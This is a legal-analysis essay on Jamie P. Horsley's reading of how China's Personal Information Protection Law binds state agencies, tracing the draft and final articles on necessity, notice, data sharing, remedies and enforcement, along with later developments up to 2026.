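# Jamie P. Horsley on how China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to state agencies

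## Horsley's question and the law she was reading

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's first comprehensive law on personal data. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's yearly sessions, passed it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Its 74 articles set conditions for collecting, using, sharing and disclosing information about people. They apply to government departments as well as companies (Caixin Global, *Six Things You Should Know About China's Personal Information Protection Law*, 2021).

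Most early commentary on the law dealt with companies. But the Chinese state also gathers huge amounts of personal data for policing, regulation, national security and welfare, and it writes and enforces the rules. Jamie P. Horsley's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* asks whether a privacy law can restrain such a state. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published it in January 2021, while the law was still a draft.

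Horsley is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and was its executive director from 2002 to 2016. She studies Chinese administrative law, the rules on what government agencies may do and how citizens can challenge them, and is especially interested in government transparency. Her CV, hosted by Brookings (2024), includes publications on open-government rules, public consultation and administrative appeals.

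Horsley wrote that applying the draft to all state bodies reflected "a largely aspirational intent at present". The draft left those bodies broad authority to use personal data for broadly defined tasks, citizens seldom win formal challenges even against ordinary government agencies, and much depended on detailed rules that nobody had yet written. But she also thought legislators could attach the new requirements to the legal infrastructure China was building for managing government information, which included duties of confidentiality, limits on official data handling, and rights to see and correct one's own records. Her doubts concern what a citizen could enforce in January 2021, so they are consistent with her hope that later rules and court cases could build on this infrastructure. She ended her DigiChina article by asking that the final law explicitly give citizens legal tools to enforce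 their privacy rights against the state.

### The draft, the law and the later commentary

Work on a Chinese data protection law began in 2003, when the State Council, China's central government, gave the task to the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A team under the scholar Zhou Hanhua studied foreign laws and produced a draft in 2005, but it never reached the legislature, as Mingli Shi recounts in DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020). The project slowly moved up from the second category of an earlier five-year legislative plan to the first category of the plan for 2018 to 2023, according to NPC Observer's legislative history of the statute, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*.

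The legislature published the first draft in October 2020 and took public comments until 19 November. A second draft followed in April 2021 and the final text in August. Horsley's article appeared between the two drafts, on 26 January 2021. It was the last of three that DigiChina ran on the first draft, after Shi's overview of 14 December 2020 and *Personal Data, Global Effects* (Lee 2021), which covered the international side on 4 January. Her CV credits the piece to New America, a think tank that published it at the time, and some scholars cite an identical Brookings copy dated 29 January. The article numbers she cites often differ from those in the final law, and legislators changed some of the provisions she discussed.

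Three later texts continue the analysis. *Seven Major Changes in China's Finalized Personal Information Protection Law*, which DigiChina (2021) published on 15 September 2021, has a section on how the final law applies to the state. DigiChina's topic guide (2021) credits the article to Alexa Lee and colleagues, and Horsley's CV does not list it, so the section counts as the group's view, not hers alone.

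Horsley next wrote about the subject in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 8 August 2022), a study of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the PIPL put in charge of coordinating and supervising data protection. The CAC is also a Communist Party office under another name, and under its Party name it was one of the law's two principal drafters.

Finally, Horsley looked back on the law in an interview, the Carter Center's *Jamie Horsley on Data Privacy and China's Social Credit System*. The interview is undated, but it followed a conference held on 26 September 2023, according to the Carter Center's *Symposium Event* page, so it probably took place in late 2023.

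### State organs, handlers and what counts as law

Horsley's question depends on a few terms that Chinese law uses more precisely than everyday English does. A *state organ* is a body of the Chinese state. State organs include legislatures, courts, procuratorates (the prosecution service), supervision commissions (which investigate official misconduct), military commissions, and government departments from the ministries in Beijing down to the townships. Government departments are called *administrative organs*, and the distinction matters because citizens can normally sue an administrative organ but have no comparable way to challenge a legislature or a court.

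A *handler* is whoever decides why and how to handle personal information. Handling covers everything done with the data, including collection, storage, use, transfer and publication. A county welfare office that keeps a register of claimants is a handler, just as a shopping app is.

*Personal information* is also broader than *privacy*. China's Civil Code treats private information, roughly what a person does not want others to know, as one part of personal information. A telephone number is personal information even if its owner doesn't mind who has it. The PIPL regulates the broader category, while many older rules on officials' duties mention only privacy.

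The most important term in Horsley's argument is *law*, which she uses only for statutes passed by the national legislature and administrative regulations issued by the State Council. Ministries also issue departmental rules, which are binding but rank lower. There are also many plans, opinions, guidance documents and notices, which rank lower still. Officials are expected to follow these policy documents, but they are typically not legally enforceable, as Horsley's study of the CAC explains.

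| Type of text | Issued by | Legal force | Example concerning personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, below only the Constitution | Civil Code |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws | Open Government Information Regulations |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies of the State Council | Binding, below administrative regulations | Industry ministry's 2011 rules for online services |
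| Policy document | State Council, ministries, Party bodies | Guides officials, but typically not legally enforceable | 2014 plan for the social credit system |

Because of this ranking, a tax bureau may have no basis in law for passing records to a housing bureau, even if a State Council policy document encourages departments to share. Horsley pointed out that policy, not law, governed sharing between departments, whereas the first draft generally required a state organ to have either the person's consent or authority in law before passing data on. Read literally, the draft could have hampered this sharing, which the government was then promoting as a cure for "information silos".

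### What already bound officials

Chinese officials had duties over personal data well before the PIPL. The Constitution obliges every state organ to obey the law, protects citizens' personal dignity and the confidentiality of their correspondence, and entitles citizens to compensation when state organs infringe their rights. These clauses have had some effect. In *Authoritarian Privacy*, a study of why China adopted privacy law, Mark Jia (2024) describes how a national legislative office, citing the freedom and privacy of correspondence, declared local regulations unlawful because they let traffic police search drivers' mobile phones.

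More specific prohibitions followed as official databases grew. A 2009 revision of the Criminal Law barred state personnel, among others, from selling personal information. In 2012 the Standing Committee forbade state agencies to leak, distort or sell such information. Article 1039 of the Civil Code, the country's basic private-law statute, then imposed a general duty of confidentiality on state organs and their staff, who must not leak personal information they learn in their work or unlawfully give it to others. The Code took effect on 1 January 2021, less than four weeks before Horsley's article appeared.

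Separate statutes impose similar duties on judges, prosecutors and supervision staff. A law on sanctions for "public employees" also covers people who work for the Communist Party as well as the state. They face punishment if they unlawfully disclose private information they acquired in their posts. Horsley noted that the authorities had prosecuted government staff, including police officers, for leaking or selling data, so this part of the older law was enforced, at least against individuals who were caught.

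The Open Government Information Regulations (OGI Regulations), which the State Council issued in 2007, are mainly meant to open government records to the public, and they presume disclosure. But an administrative organ must withhold private information unless the person consents or the public interest outweighs the objection. The regulations also let people see the records an agency holds about them and ask for corrections, and anyone dissatisfied with the response can appeal or sue. Litigants had already used these provisions, and Horsley cites the resulting cases as evidence that limits on official data handling can work in practice. The cases are good evidence that limits can work when administrative organs release records, but they provide little evidence about whether an agency should have collected the data in the first place.

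Most of the older rules have the same gap. They forbid officials to leak, sell or publish what they know, but there was less regulation of how much data the state could gather and how it could use that data internally. Horsley mentions statutes and administrative regulations that increasingly limited agencies to what was required by their statutory duties (the tasks that laws or administrative regulations assign to them). But many of the detailed limits were in policy documents. For instance, State Council measures of 2016 required departments to collect information lawfully, stay within their legal authority, and explain why they needed another department's data before receiving it.

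The social credit system shows this pattern. Horsley describes it as a large project for collecting and sharing regulatory records, such as fines, court orders and professional licences, mainly about businesses and the people who run them, although it is known abroad as a score for every citizen. It grew out of an effort to build trust between strangers in a market economy, for which the State Council's legislative office asked her centre at Yale around 2002 to research American consumer credit reporting. Some of the system is based on binding law. State Council regulations cover credit reporting and the publication of company records, and the Civil Code lets people ask for wrong credit information to be corrected or deleted. In early 2021, most of the remainder was based on policy. The founding plan of 2014 called for rules on personal information. Guidance in 2016 prohibited the collection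 of personal credit records without legal authority. Under further guidance in December 2020, agencies were to collect no more than necessary and to state their purpose, method and scope.

The first draft of the PIPL contained much the same principles. For state organs, it mostly put limits that officials already knew from policy documents into a statute, and applied them to courts, legislatures and procuratorates as well as ministries. This is why Horsley could call the project aspirational without calling it empty. But an agency used to treating these limits as internal guidance may not treat them differently once they appear in a law.

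### Public pressure for privacy

In Horsley's account, the one-party state put such limits on itself because people wanted them. She wrote in 2021 that many citizens seemed "rather untroubled" by official data collection compared with the commercial kind. They complained about data being hacked, leaked or illegally sold after it was collected, whoever held it. Some also objected to the public blacklists on which courts name people who have not paid their judgments.

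Facial recognition and the pandemic led people to complain about the collection of personal data as well as leaks. During COVID-19, citizens challenged excessive data collection through facial recognition and other surveillance technology, sometimes in court, and some cities responded with bans. Regulators acknowledged that personal information had become one of the public's most direct concerns. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council went further in a December 2020 notice on preparations for the New Year and Spring Festival holidays. They listed violations of citizens' personal information among the risks to social stability, which is a subject Chinese leaders take seriously.

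In her Carter Center interview, Horsley described how, as the market economy grew, women who had just given birth in hospital began to get calls from sellers of baby products and wondered how the callers knew. She said banks, companies, police officers and other officials sold data illegally. She argued that a government that does not face elections still has to keep its legitimacy, and that people had very quickly come to expect it to protect their privacy. She also cited the end of the zero-COVID policy, when people pushed to get rid of the health codes that had governed their movements, and local governments dropped plans to make the codes permanent.

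The health-code episode happened after the PIPL took effect, so it cannot explain why legislators wrote the law. It does show that people would object to data collection by the state, and not only to leaks. A harder problem for her account is that the State Council commissioned the drafting work in 2003, long before facial recognition or pandemic apps. There were other motives too, including the growth of the digital economy and national security, and Jia has since developed a fuller theory of how they relate to public discontent. Public pressure probably explains the law's rise up the agenda and the sharper official language of 2020 better than it explains why the project began.

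Public anger about leaks and illegal sales of personal information was not necessarily aimed mainly at the state. Horsley said in the interview that the law applies to the government but is "primarily directed at the private sector companies". Such anger gives leaders good reason to discipline a careless hospital or a corrupt police officer, but much less reason to limit what the police as an institution may collect.

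## What state bodies may do with personal data

The PIPL has a five-article section on state organs. Article 33, the first of the five, applies the whole law to state organs except where the section has a special rule. Agencies therefore follow mostly the same rules as companies, and most of the differences come from a few exemptions.

The table matches the provisions of the first draft with those of the final law. DigiChina has published English translations of the first draft (Creemers, Shi and Dudley, *Translation*, 2020), the second draft of April 2021 (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021) and the law as passed (Creemers and Webster, *Translation*, 2021).

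| Subject | First draft | Final law | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 13 | 13 | New sentence: no consent needed where another ground applies |
| Necessity and legal authority | 34 | 34 | None |
| Notice and its exceptions | 18, 19, 35 | 17, 18, 35 | Consent removed from Article 35 |
| Sharing | 24, 36 | 23 | Special rule for state organs removed |
| Publication | 26, 36 | 25 | Special rule for state organs removed |
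| Automated decisions | 25 | 24 | Ban on unfair price differences added |
| Public cameras | 27 | 26 | Limit on purpose replaces ban on passing images on |
| Storage in China | 37 | 36 | Security assessment replaces risk assessment |
| Bodies exercising public functions | None | 37 | New in the second draft |
| Data officers, audits, impact assessments | 51, 53, 54 | 52, 54, 55–56 | Little change |

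### Legal basis and necessity

An agency needs a ground under Article 13 before it collects personal data. The grounds include consent, a contract with the person, a public health emergency, and that the handling is necessary to fulfil statutory duties or obligations. Agencies will use this last ground most, and the first draft of the law also included it. Horsley took that draft to mean that state organs had to notify people and obtain their consent unless a statutory duty, an emergency or some other public interest made the handling necessary. The second draft added a sentence confirming that handlers don't need consent if they have another ground, and the final law kept it.

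Article 34 requires a state organ to follow the powers and procedures in laws or administrative regulations, and not to go beyond what its statutory duties make necessary. Legislators did not change this article between the first draft and the last. It is stricter in one respect than any rule companies face, because an agency's power must come from a statute or a State Council regulation, while a company can choose its own purpose if it is clear and reasonable.

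Article 34 measures necessity against duties that other laws define, so it restrains a state body much less when those duties are broad. For example, a bureau required by law to pay pensions to elderly residents needs their ages, addresses and bank details, but would struggle to explain why it needs a record of their movements. For a body required by law to maintain public order, movements, contacts and purchases could all look necessary, and officials can nearly always find a use for more data.

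Horsley raised this problem when she remarked that state organs would keep broad authority to perform "broad statutory functions", and she described China's national security legislation as expansive. The PIPL partly addresses it. The word "necessary" sets a stricter test than "useful" would, and Article 6 requires every handler to collect as little as possible and to use the method that affects people least. A reviewer who took Article 6 seriously could ask whether the public-order body had a less intrusive way to do its job. But the PIPL cannot make a vague duty precise, so the limit will probably work better for pension offices than for the police.

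### Notice, and the removal of consent

An agency with a legal basis for handling personal data must normally tell people how it does so. Under Article 17 it has to give its name and contact details, the purpose and method of handling, the categories of data, how long it will keep them, and how people can exercise their rights. It may do this by publishing its handling rules. Article 35 applies this duty to state organs, with two exceptions. They are exempt when laws or administrative regulations require confidentiality or make notice unnecessary, as companies are under Article 18. Only state organs are also exempt when notice would impede their statutory duties.

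Horsley wrote that the exceptions in the draft "presumably would apply to national security and law enforcement matters". The "presumably" is warranted because neither the draft nor the final law names those fields. The exceptions depend on whether giving notice would interfere with the agency's work. Police officers investigating a suspect have an obvious case for secrecy, and a tax bureau planning an inspection might have one, but officers issuing identity cards do not. The agency itself makes the first judgement in each case.

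Article 45 entitles people to consult and copy their own data. Both drafts of the law denied that right only where laws or administrative regulations required secrecy or made notice unnecessary. The final text added the exceptions in Article 35. So if an agency can handle someone's data without telling them because notice would impede its work, it can also refuse to show them the data.

The final law also removed the consent requirement from Article 35. In the first draft, a state organ carrying out its statutory duties had to notify people and obtain their consent, unless secrecy rules applied or doing so would impede those duties. This conflicted with Article 13, which treated statutory duties as an alternative to consent. The second draft made the conflict worse, because its Article 13 expressly waived consent while its Article 35 still required it. DigiChina's article on the final law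 suggested that legislators perhaps presumed state organs always handle data as their statutory duties require, and so never need consent. This explanation is plausible given the conflict between Articles 13 and 35.

Horsley's reading of the draft implies that people lost little when the final law dropped the consent requirement, because the statutory-duties ground already made consent unnecessary. They lost more if the old Article 35 is read literally, since a welfare office would have had to ask claimants for permission unless asking got in the way of its work. Now the office has to inform claimants but doesn't need their permission. Consent still matters when an agency steps outside its duties, for instance to put claimants' photographs in a brochure. The presumption DigiChina described has an obvious weakness, because whether an agency is acting within its duties is what Article 34 is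 supposed to test.

### Passing data on and publishing it

Article 36 of the law's first draft barred state organs from publishing personal information or providing it to others unless laws or administrative regulations provided for this or the person consented. Horsley took "others" to include other state organs. DigiChina noted that the second draft dropped the article "without explanation".

State organs are still subject to the general rules. Under Article 23, a handler that provides personal data to another handler must inform the individual of the recipient, purpose and method, and obtain separate consent, meaning consent specific to that transfer. Article 25 forbids handlers from publishing personal data without separate consent. DigiChina pointed out that Article 25 applies to state organs in principle, and that the OGI Regulations also govern what they disclose.

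However, the second draft made two other changes. It added the sentence in Article 13 that waives consent where another ground applies. It also deleted the general publication rule's exception for cases where laws or administrative regulations provided otherwise. The drafters seem to have been trying to gather the exceptions in Article 13, and may therefore have thought the special rule for state organs redundant. This is an inference from the texts, but it fits all three changes.

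The final law is looser than the draft. Draft Article 36 prohibited transfers by default, with listed exceptions, and an agency needed a law or administrative regulation that provided for the transfer. The final law drops that default. Under Article 13, an agency can argue that a transfer is necessary for a statutory duty, which is easier to claim when the duty is broad. Article 34 limits this somewhat, because the agency's powers and procedures must still come from laws or administrative regulations.

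### A worked example: addresses for the pension office

Suppose a city's social security bureau wants to check where its pension claimants live, and the police hold their addresses in the household register. Article 13 gives the bureau a legal ground to obtain the addresses if a law or administrative regulation makes it responsible for pensions and residence affects who qualifies. Article 34 limits its request to what is necessary for that duty. Claimants' current addresses probably are, but the whole city's register and a list of hotels where claimants have stayed are not.

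The police are also handlers, and giving the bureau an address counts as handling, so they need their own legal ground. That ground is harder to establish because police duties include keeping the register but not paying pensions, and Article 13 does not specify whose duties must make a transfer necessary. The police might rely on the bureau's duty, or on a legal obligation to share data if one existed. The second argument was weak in January 2021, when most sharing rules were in policy documents rather than law.

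Claimants should still learn about the transfer. Telling them would hardly impede a routine address check, so the exception in Article 35 shouldn't apply, and published handling rules could be enough to inform them. But claimants can't veto the check, and they can't withdraw consent later because neither body relied on it.

Now suppose an insurer wants the addresses of a delivery company's customers. The delivery company has to give the same kind of notice, but it also needs each customer's separate consent, unless it can show that the transfer is necessary for a contract with the customer or falls under another ground in Article 13. Customers can refuse consent or later withdraw it. The insurer doesn't need a statute authorising it to seek the addresses. The law therefore protects the customer mainly by offering a choice, while the pensioner's protection depends mainly on somebody enforcing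 the limits on official power.

### Automated decisions, cameras and storage

State organs are not exempt from Article 24, which covers automated decisions. If a computer program makes a decision with a major influence on someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by the program alone. The final law is narrower than the first draft, which gave these rights to anyone who believed the influence was major, whether or not it was. Horsley noted only that state organs would have to comply with the draft rule. These rights could matter a good deal to someone whose benefit claim a program had rejected, provided the agency had told them that a program was involved.

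Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them and clear signs are posted. The first draft barred operators from publishing the images or giving them to others without separate consent or legal authority. The final law instead bars operators from using the images for purposes other than public security without separate consent. Agencies can exchange footage more easily under the new wording, as long as the purpose stays the same.

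Tianjin Daily's *从“记好账”到“用好数”* (2026) describes a city platform that combines video from the water, police and emergency departments. During heavy rain in the summer of 2026, its software identified flooded roads and sent warnings. This use easily fits Article 26's public security purpose, since the Chinese term also covers public safety. The platform also supports transport management, which would be harder to justify if the images identified individuals. Article 26 also refers to other state rules, and in 2025 the State Council issued regulations on public video systems.

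Article 36 of the final law requires state organs to store personal information in mainland China. They may send it abroad only if truly necessary and only after a security assessment. Companies face a similar storage rule only if they operate critical information infrastructure or handle more data than a threshold set by the CAC. Horsley reasonably left this rule out, since it has little to do with what the state itself may do with the data.

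Article 37 deals with a gap in the draft Horsley was reading. It covers organisations that exercise public powers but are not state organs, such as a public university awarding degrees. The second draft applied the rules for state organs to these bodies when they handle data for such work, but only if they were authorised by laws and administrative regulations. The final law also covers bodies authorised by local regulations, because its wording is "laws and regulations", which includes local regulations in Chinese legal usage. The exemption from notice and the limit of necessity both apply to these bodies. Article 72 leaves government work on statistics and archives to other laws where those laws have their own provisions on personal information.

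### Data officers, audits and impact assessments

Chapter V of the PIPL requires all handlers to audit their compliance regularly. Those with more data than a threshold set by the CAC must also appoint a personal information protection officer. Handlers must assess the impact before they handle sensitive data, make automated decisions or pass data to another handler, and must keep the assessment for at least three years. In the pension example, the police would have to make this assessment before sending any addresses.

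Soon after the law passed, DigiChina asked whether state organs would in fact have to meet these requirements. It cited Credit China, a large public platform for social credit information, and the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, which China's economic planning agency runs for other departments.

The law's text suggests that state organs have the duties that Chapter V places on personal information handlers. Article 33 applies the whole law to state organs, and the section written for them makes no exception for Chapter V. Horsley seems to have assumed that the audit requirement covered state organs, because she urged them to publish the audits the draft required. Some duties fit agencies badly, however. Article 58 requires large internet platforms with complex "business models" to set up an independent supervisory body and publish social responsibility reports, and it is unclear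 whether that term covers a government website like Credit China.

Article 2 of the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*, 2024), in force since 1 January 2025, applies them to the handling of network data in China generally. The regulations also add detail to the existing rules on personal information, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on network data security management* (2024). In May 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines on compliance audits, listed in Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2025).

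Under further measures that took effect on 20 August 2026, handlers of "important data" must assess security risks every year, and regulators encourage other handlers to do so at least every three years. An expert in Hualong's *网络数据安全新规施行 你的个人信息多了一道“防护门”* (2026) compared the assessments to regular health checks for the data that companies and platforms hold, though agencies may hold important data too. Chapter V probably binds agencies formally, but most practical compliance work has focused on companies.

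### Sharing between agencies since 2025

Horsley wrote that policy governed data sharing between departments. The main policy at the time was the State Council's 2016 measures, which presumed that departments could share the information they produced and used catalogues to sort it into data for unconditional sharing, restricted sharing or no sharing. Departments shared social credit records in a similar way. December 2020 guidance allowed agencies to disclose personal credit information on the basis of consent, laws, regulations, or State Council decisions and orders. Draft Article 36 would have been stricter, allowing disclosure only on the basis of consent, laws or administrative regulations.

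Legal authority for sharing came gradually. In June 2021, Shenzhen's legislature adopted the *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone On Data*, partly to promote the free flow of data. The national Data Security Law of the same year called for a standardised sharing system, according to Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025). But the State Council General Office set out the plan for building that system in another policy document, *全国一体化政务大数据体系建设指南* (2022), where it acknowledged that security safeguards were incomplete.

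The rules changed on 1 August 2025, when the Government Data Sharing Regulations took effect. Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) describes them as the first national administrative regulation on government data sharing. They cover data that government departments collect or generate in their lawful duties, except state and work secrets. The legal scholar Zhao Peng, whom China Policy cites, called them groundbreaking because they set out national procedures, safeguards and legal responsibilities for sharing.

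Horsley's objection about the form of the rules no longer holds for ordinary government departments, because an administrative regulation counts as law in her sense. The police in the pension example can now cite one, and the transfer would probably have satisfied even draft Article 36. But the regulations deal with the data of government departments, so they do not clearly authorize the lists of judgment defaulters that courts contribute to the social credit system.

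The regulations mainly favour sharing. Departments may not invent conditions that obstruct it, and they must handle requests within set time limits, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary (2025). If shared data is enough for a department's work, it may not collect the same data again, a rule that also appears in Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025). This spares people from giving the same information repeatedly, but it also means that offices will more often use information that people gave to another office for a different purpose.

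The regulations cite the PIPL in their first article and make a department that receives data responsible for keeping it secure. The agencies that oversee sharing must protect personal information and carry out security assessments, according to MLex's *China enacts regulations to boost government data sharing, effective Aug. 1* (2025). However, a secure transfer can still give an office data it doesn't need.

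Chen Jinbo (2025), in *政府數據共享活動的結構性治理*, compared disorderly sharing of government data to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource that nobody exclusively owns. Chen also found the opposite problem, departments hoarding data, and blamed both on inadequate technology, ill-suited government structures and law that lagged behind. China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System* argued that, if the plan succeeds, the Party will have "a powerful tool for enhancing control".

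Under the new system, Tianjin officials, for example, drew up a list of data that departments will not share. All other data circulates across the city at all times, Tianjin Daily reported in November 2026. The city's catalogue has more than 70,000 entries. One platform uses shared data, including a citywide blacklist of individuals, to check who qualifies for 79 kinds of subsidy, which have reached over two million people.

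Tianjin lets data move unless officials have listed it, whereas draft Article 36 prohibited a transfer unless something authorised it. Tianjin's approach does not necessarily violate Article 34, since a department could still limit its staff to the records each task requires. But officials using a catalogue decide once whether a whole class of data can be shared, while necessity depends on who wants which record and why. For example, a blacklist entry might be relevant to a farm subsidy if it records subsidy fraud, but irrelevant if it records an unpaid private debt.

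By August 2026 the national data-sharing hub had supported more than 550 billion data calls, according to CCTV News's *我国加快推进公共数据开放共享 赋能千行百业* (2026). That total includes non-personal data, so it doesn't measure how much personal information was shared.

Governments are also licensing public data to outside operators. Interim measures posted in January 2025, the *公共数据资源登记管理暂行办法*, require Party and government bodies to register the data they license and to protect personal information when they do. Guo Qian (2026) reported in *国家数据局：规范开展公共数据授权运营* that 25 provincial-level regions had begun licensing by August 2026 and that the ministry responsible for social security was preparing to. Anonymised data falls outside the PIPL. If the data still identified people, an agency would have to explain why supplying it to a commercial operator was necessary for a statutory duty, which would be harder than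 justifying the transfer of an address to the pension office.

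## Who can hold a state body to the law

When an agency mishandles personal data, the person affected can ask the agency to correct the problem, complain to another authority, or go to court. Horsley reviewed these remedies in the law's first draft and found that many already existed in some form. She was least confident about those that depend on courts. Legislators kept the remedies in the final law and added an explicit right to sue when a handler refuses a request.

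### Requests and complaints

People can see and copy their data under Article 45, have errors corrected under Article 46, and demand deletion under Article 47 if, for example, the handler no longer needs the data or obtained it unlawfully. People already had the rights to see and correct government files, and Horsley noted in DigiChina that they could also already dispute errors in social credit files and in reports from the Credit Reference Center, a government-sponsored credit bureau.

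The right to deletion was the larger addition. However, if a retention period set by law or administrative regulation hasn't expired, the handler may keep the data but must stop using it. These rights also do little for people whose data an agency handles in secret, because they can't ask it to correct or delete records they don't know about.

Under Article 65, anyone can complain to the departments responsible for protecting personal information, which must deal with the complaint promptly and report the outcome. These departments can question people, copy records, inspect premises and, with internal approval, seize equipment. Horsley added that most state organs had online channels for complaints and petitions, and that people could report Party bodies to the Party's discipline inspectors.

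A person who complains has little control over how the complaint is handled. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law excludes lawsuits over how agencies register, forward or review petitions. It also excludes lawsuits over a superior agency's internal supervision of a lower one, such as inspections and instructions to perform its duties.

### Discipline for officials, fines for companies

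If a state organ fails in its duties under the PIPL, Article 68 requires its superior organ or a data protection department to order it to correct the problem. The officials directly responsible face disciplinary sanctions. Horsley described these as internal redress mechanisms that already existed in Chinese law.

Companies face much heavier penalties under Article 66. Regulators can confiscate unlawful income, suspend an app, and fine a company up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct a violation. In serious cases the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, and the company can lose its business licence. Managers can also be fined up to 1 million yuan and temporarily barred from senior posts. Article 66 is not expressly limited to companies, but Article 68 gives state organs their own rule, and a fine based on revenue would be hard to apply to a county bureau.

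The CAC has used its powers against large companies. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi about 8.02 billion yuan in 2022 for violations that included collecting excessive data on users and drivers, and it fined the academic database CNKI 50 million yuan in 2023.

Fining agencies has drawbacks, because the money would come from public funds and a welfare office with a smaller budget might serve claimants worse. Discipline affects the officials who made the decision, and the threat of it probably does influence them. Jia cites an interview with a Beijing legal academic as evidence that local officials sometimes wanted clearer mandates for social credit work, because data breaches could get them into legal or disciplinary trouble.

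However, it works best against officials who break their superiors' rules. A city government has little reason to order a correction if it told its bureaus to collect the data or uses the data itself. The data protection departments are more independent of the bureau, but they may lack the standing to confront a powerful one. Interviewed by Kuo in *In a League of Its Own*, Rogier Creemers, a Leiden University scholar of Chinese technology policy, said that the CAC and the police ministry had spent years in turf conflicts over data protection, and that the CAC leaves most enforcement to local offices, which vary in competence. A county cyberspace office would need strong political backing to order the county police to delete a database.

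Under Article 67, violations go into the handler's credit file and become public as other laws provide. Horsley noted that administrative organs and their staff also have such files.

Under Article 71, criminal liability depends on other statutes. The Criminal Law allows fines on organisations that sell or illegally provide personal data, and Horsley thought this included state organs "at least theoretically". Prosecutors can more easily charge the individual who sold the data. A bureau with poor security may escape criminal liability even if its carelessness made the theft possible. In May 2026, the Supreme People's Court said that thefts and leaks often resulted from inadequate data management by "certain governments", businesses and online platforms (Cao, 2026, *Top court highlights major personal information infringement cases*).

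### The route to court

Under Article 69, a handler that causes harm must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. This helps victims, who rarely know how a leak happened. The amount depends on the victim's loss or the handler's gain, or on the circumstances if neither is clear. But Article 69 does not specify whether a claim against an agency belongs in civil or administrative litigation. Horsley thought people should be able to sue administrative organs for compensation for their actions and failures to act, though the draft set out no procedure.

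Horsley doubted that courts would readily hear cases against state agencies. Chinese courts register cases under causes of action listed by the Supreme People's Court. In December 2020 the court added "disputes over privacy and personal information protection" to its civil list, which made it easier to sue companies and private individuals, but it did not add them to its administrative list. Horsley thought this omission left it uncertain whether courts would enforce the rules against agencies, at least until the PIPL passed.

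Chinese courts cannot hear administrative lawsuits about foreign policy or national defence, and Horsley described them as reluctant to judge national security matters. She also doubted that anyone could get a formal remedy or compensation from legislatures or courts without clear procedures in other laws, because these bodies are not administrative organs. The lawsuits that courts accept against agencies seldom succeed, although she thought they could encourage improvements.

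The point about causes of action is probably the weakest of these. Article 2 of the Administrative Litigation Law lets people sue if they believe an administrative act has infringed their lawful rights and interests, whether or not their claim matches a listed cause of action. Courts were already hearing some privacy cases against agencies. Earlier court rules posted by the Liyang government required courts to accept lawsuits from people who said an agency had disclosed their private information or refused to correct a record about them. Plaintiffs could also claim compensation. Still, a judge who is nervous about a case against the local government can use the lack of a listed cause of action as a convenient reason to turn it away.

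Zhitong Finance (2025) reported that the court amended the civil list again, effective 1 January 2026, to help with filing, trials and judicial statistics. The court does not appear to have added personal information disputes to the administrative list, so the difference Horsley noticed seems to remain. It matters less now that a national statute gives people the underlying rights.

#### How far Article 50 answers her

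The final version of Article 50 requires handlers to give reasons when they reject a person's request, and lets that person sue "according to the law". DigiChina's 2021 article on the final law concluded that this "should cover administrative litigation against government handlers". That is the natural reading, because the PIPL applies to state organs unless it makes an exception, and Article 50 makes none.

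Article 50 could let someone challenge the original collection of data. Suppose a county bureau has recorded residents' religious beliefs though no duty requires it. A resident can ask the bureau to delete the record under Article 47 because the handling was unlawful. If the bureau refuses, she can sue over the refusal, and the court would have to consider whether the bureau exceeded its statutory duties. This goes further than the older disclosure cases, which mostly concerned what agencies released or refused to correct.

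But a citizen must sue "according to the law," which means under the ordinary rules on lawsuits, and these contain several obstacles. The 2018 interpretation excludes acts that the Criminal Procedure Law expressly authorizes the police and state security organs to carry out. A person might sue the police over an error in the household register, but not over data they lawfully seized in a criminal investigation. The interpretation also excludes acts with no legal effect outside the administration, and preparatory steps such as research and consultation. An agency could argue that collecting data or passing it to another office is one of these excluded acts, and that the citizen must wait until someone uses the data to make a decision about her. A court could answer that the PIPL protects people against unlawful collection and sharing even when no decision follows, but Article 50 does not settle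 the point.

Article 50 does little to help people sue courts and legislatures. As personal information handlers, these bodies must answer people's requests, but the Administrative Litigation Law still covers only administrative organs and organisations that laws, regulations or rules authorise to act. Article 50 therefore largely resolves Horsley's doubt about whether people can sue ordinary agencies, but mostly does not resolve her doubts about security matters and other state organs.

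People who want to stop agencies publishing their data can also use the Supreme People's Court's rules on government information cases, the revised version of which took effect on 1 June 2025. As before, the agency must prove that its decision to disclose or withhold information was lawful. According to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues New Rules for Government Information Disclosure Cases* (2025), a plaintiff can ask for private information to stay unpublished unless withholding it would seriously harm the public interest. This option is valuable because compensation can't make published information private again.

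Prosecutors may sue under Article 70 when a violation affects many people. Liu and Su (2024) note in *Justification of the Administrative Public Interest Litigation System for Personal Information Protection* that scholars disagree about whether this includes lawsuits against agencies.

### The legal status of the CAC

The CAC coordinates enforcement of the PIPL, but it is unclear who could enforce the law against the CAC. In a 2022 DigiChina study, Horsley traced this problem to a March 2018 reorganisation. The State Council described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The nameplates are those of the state regulator and the office serving the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs.

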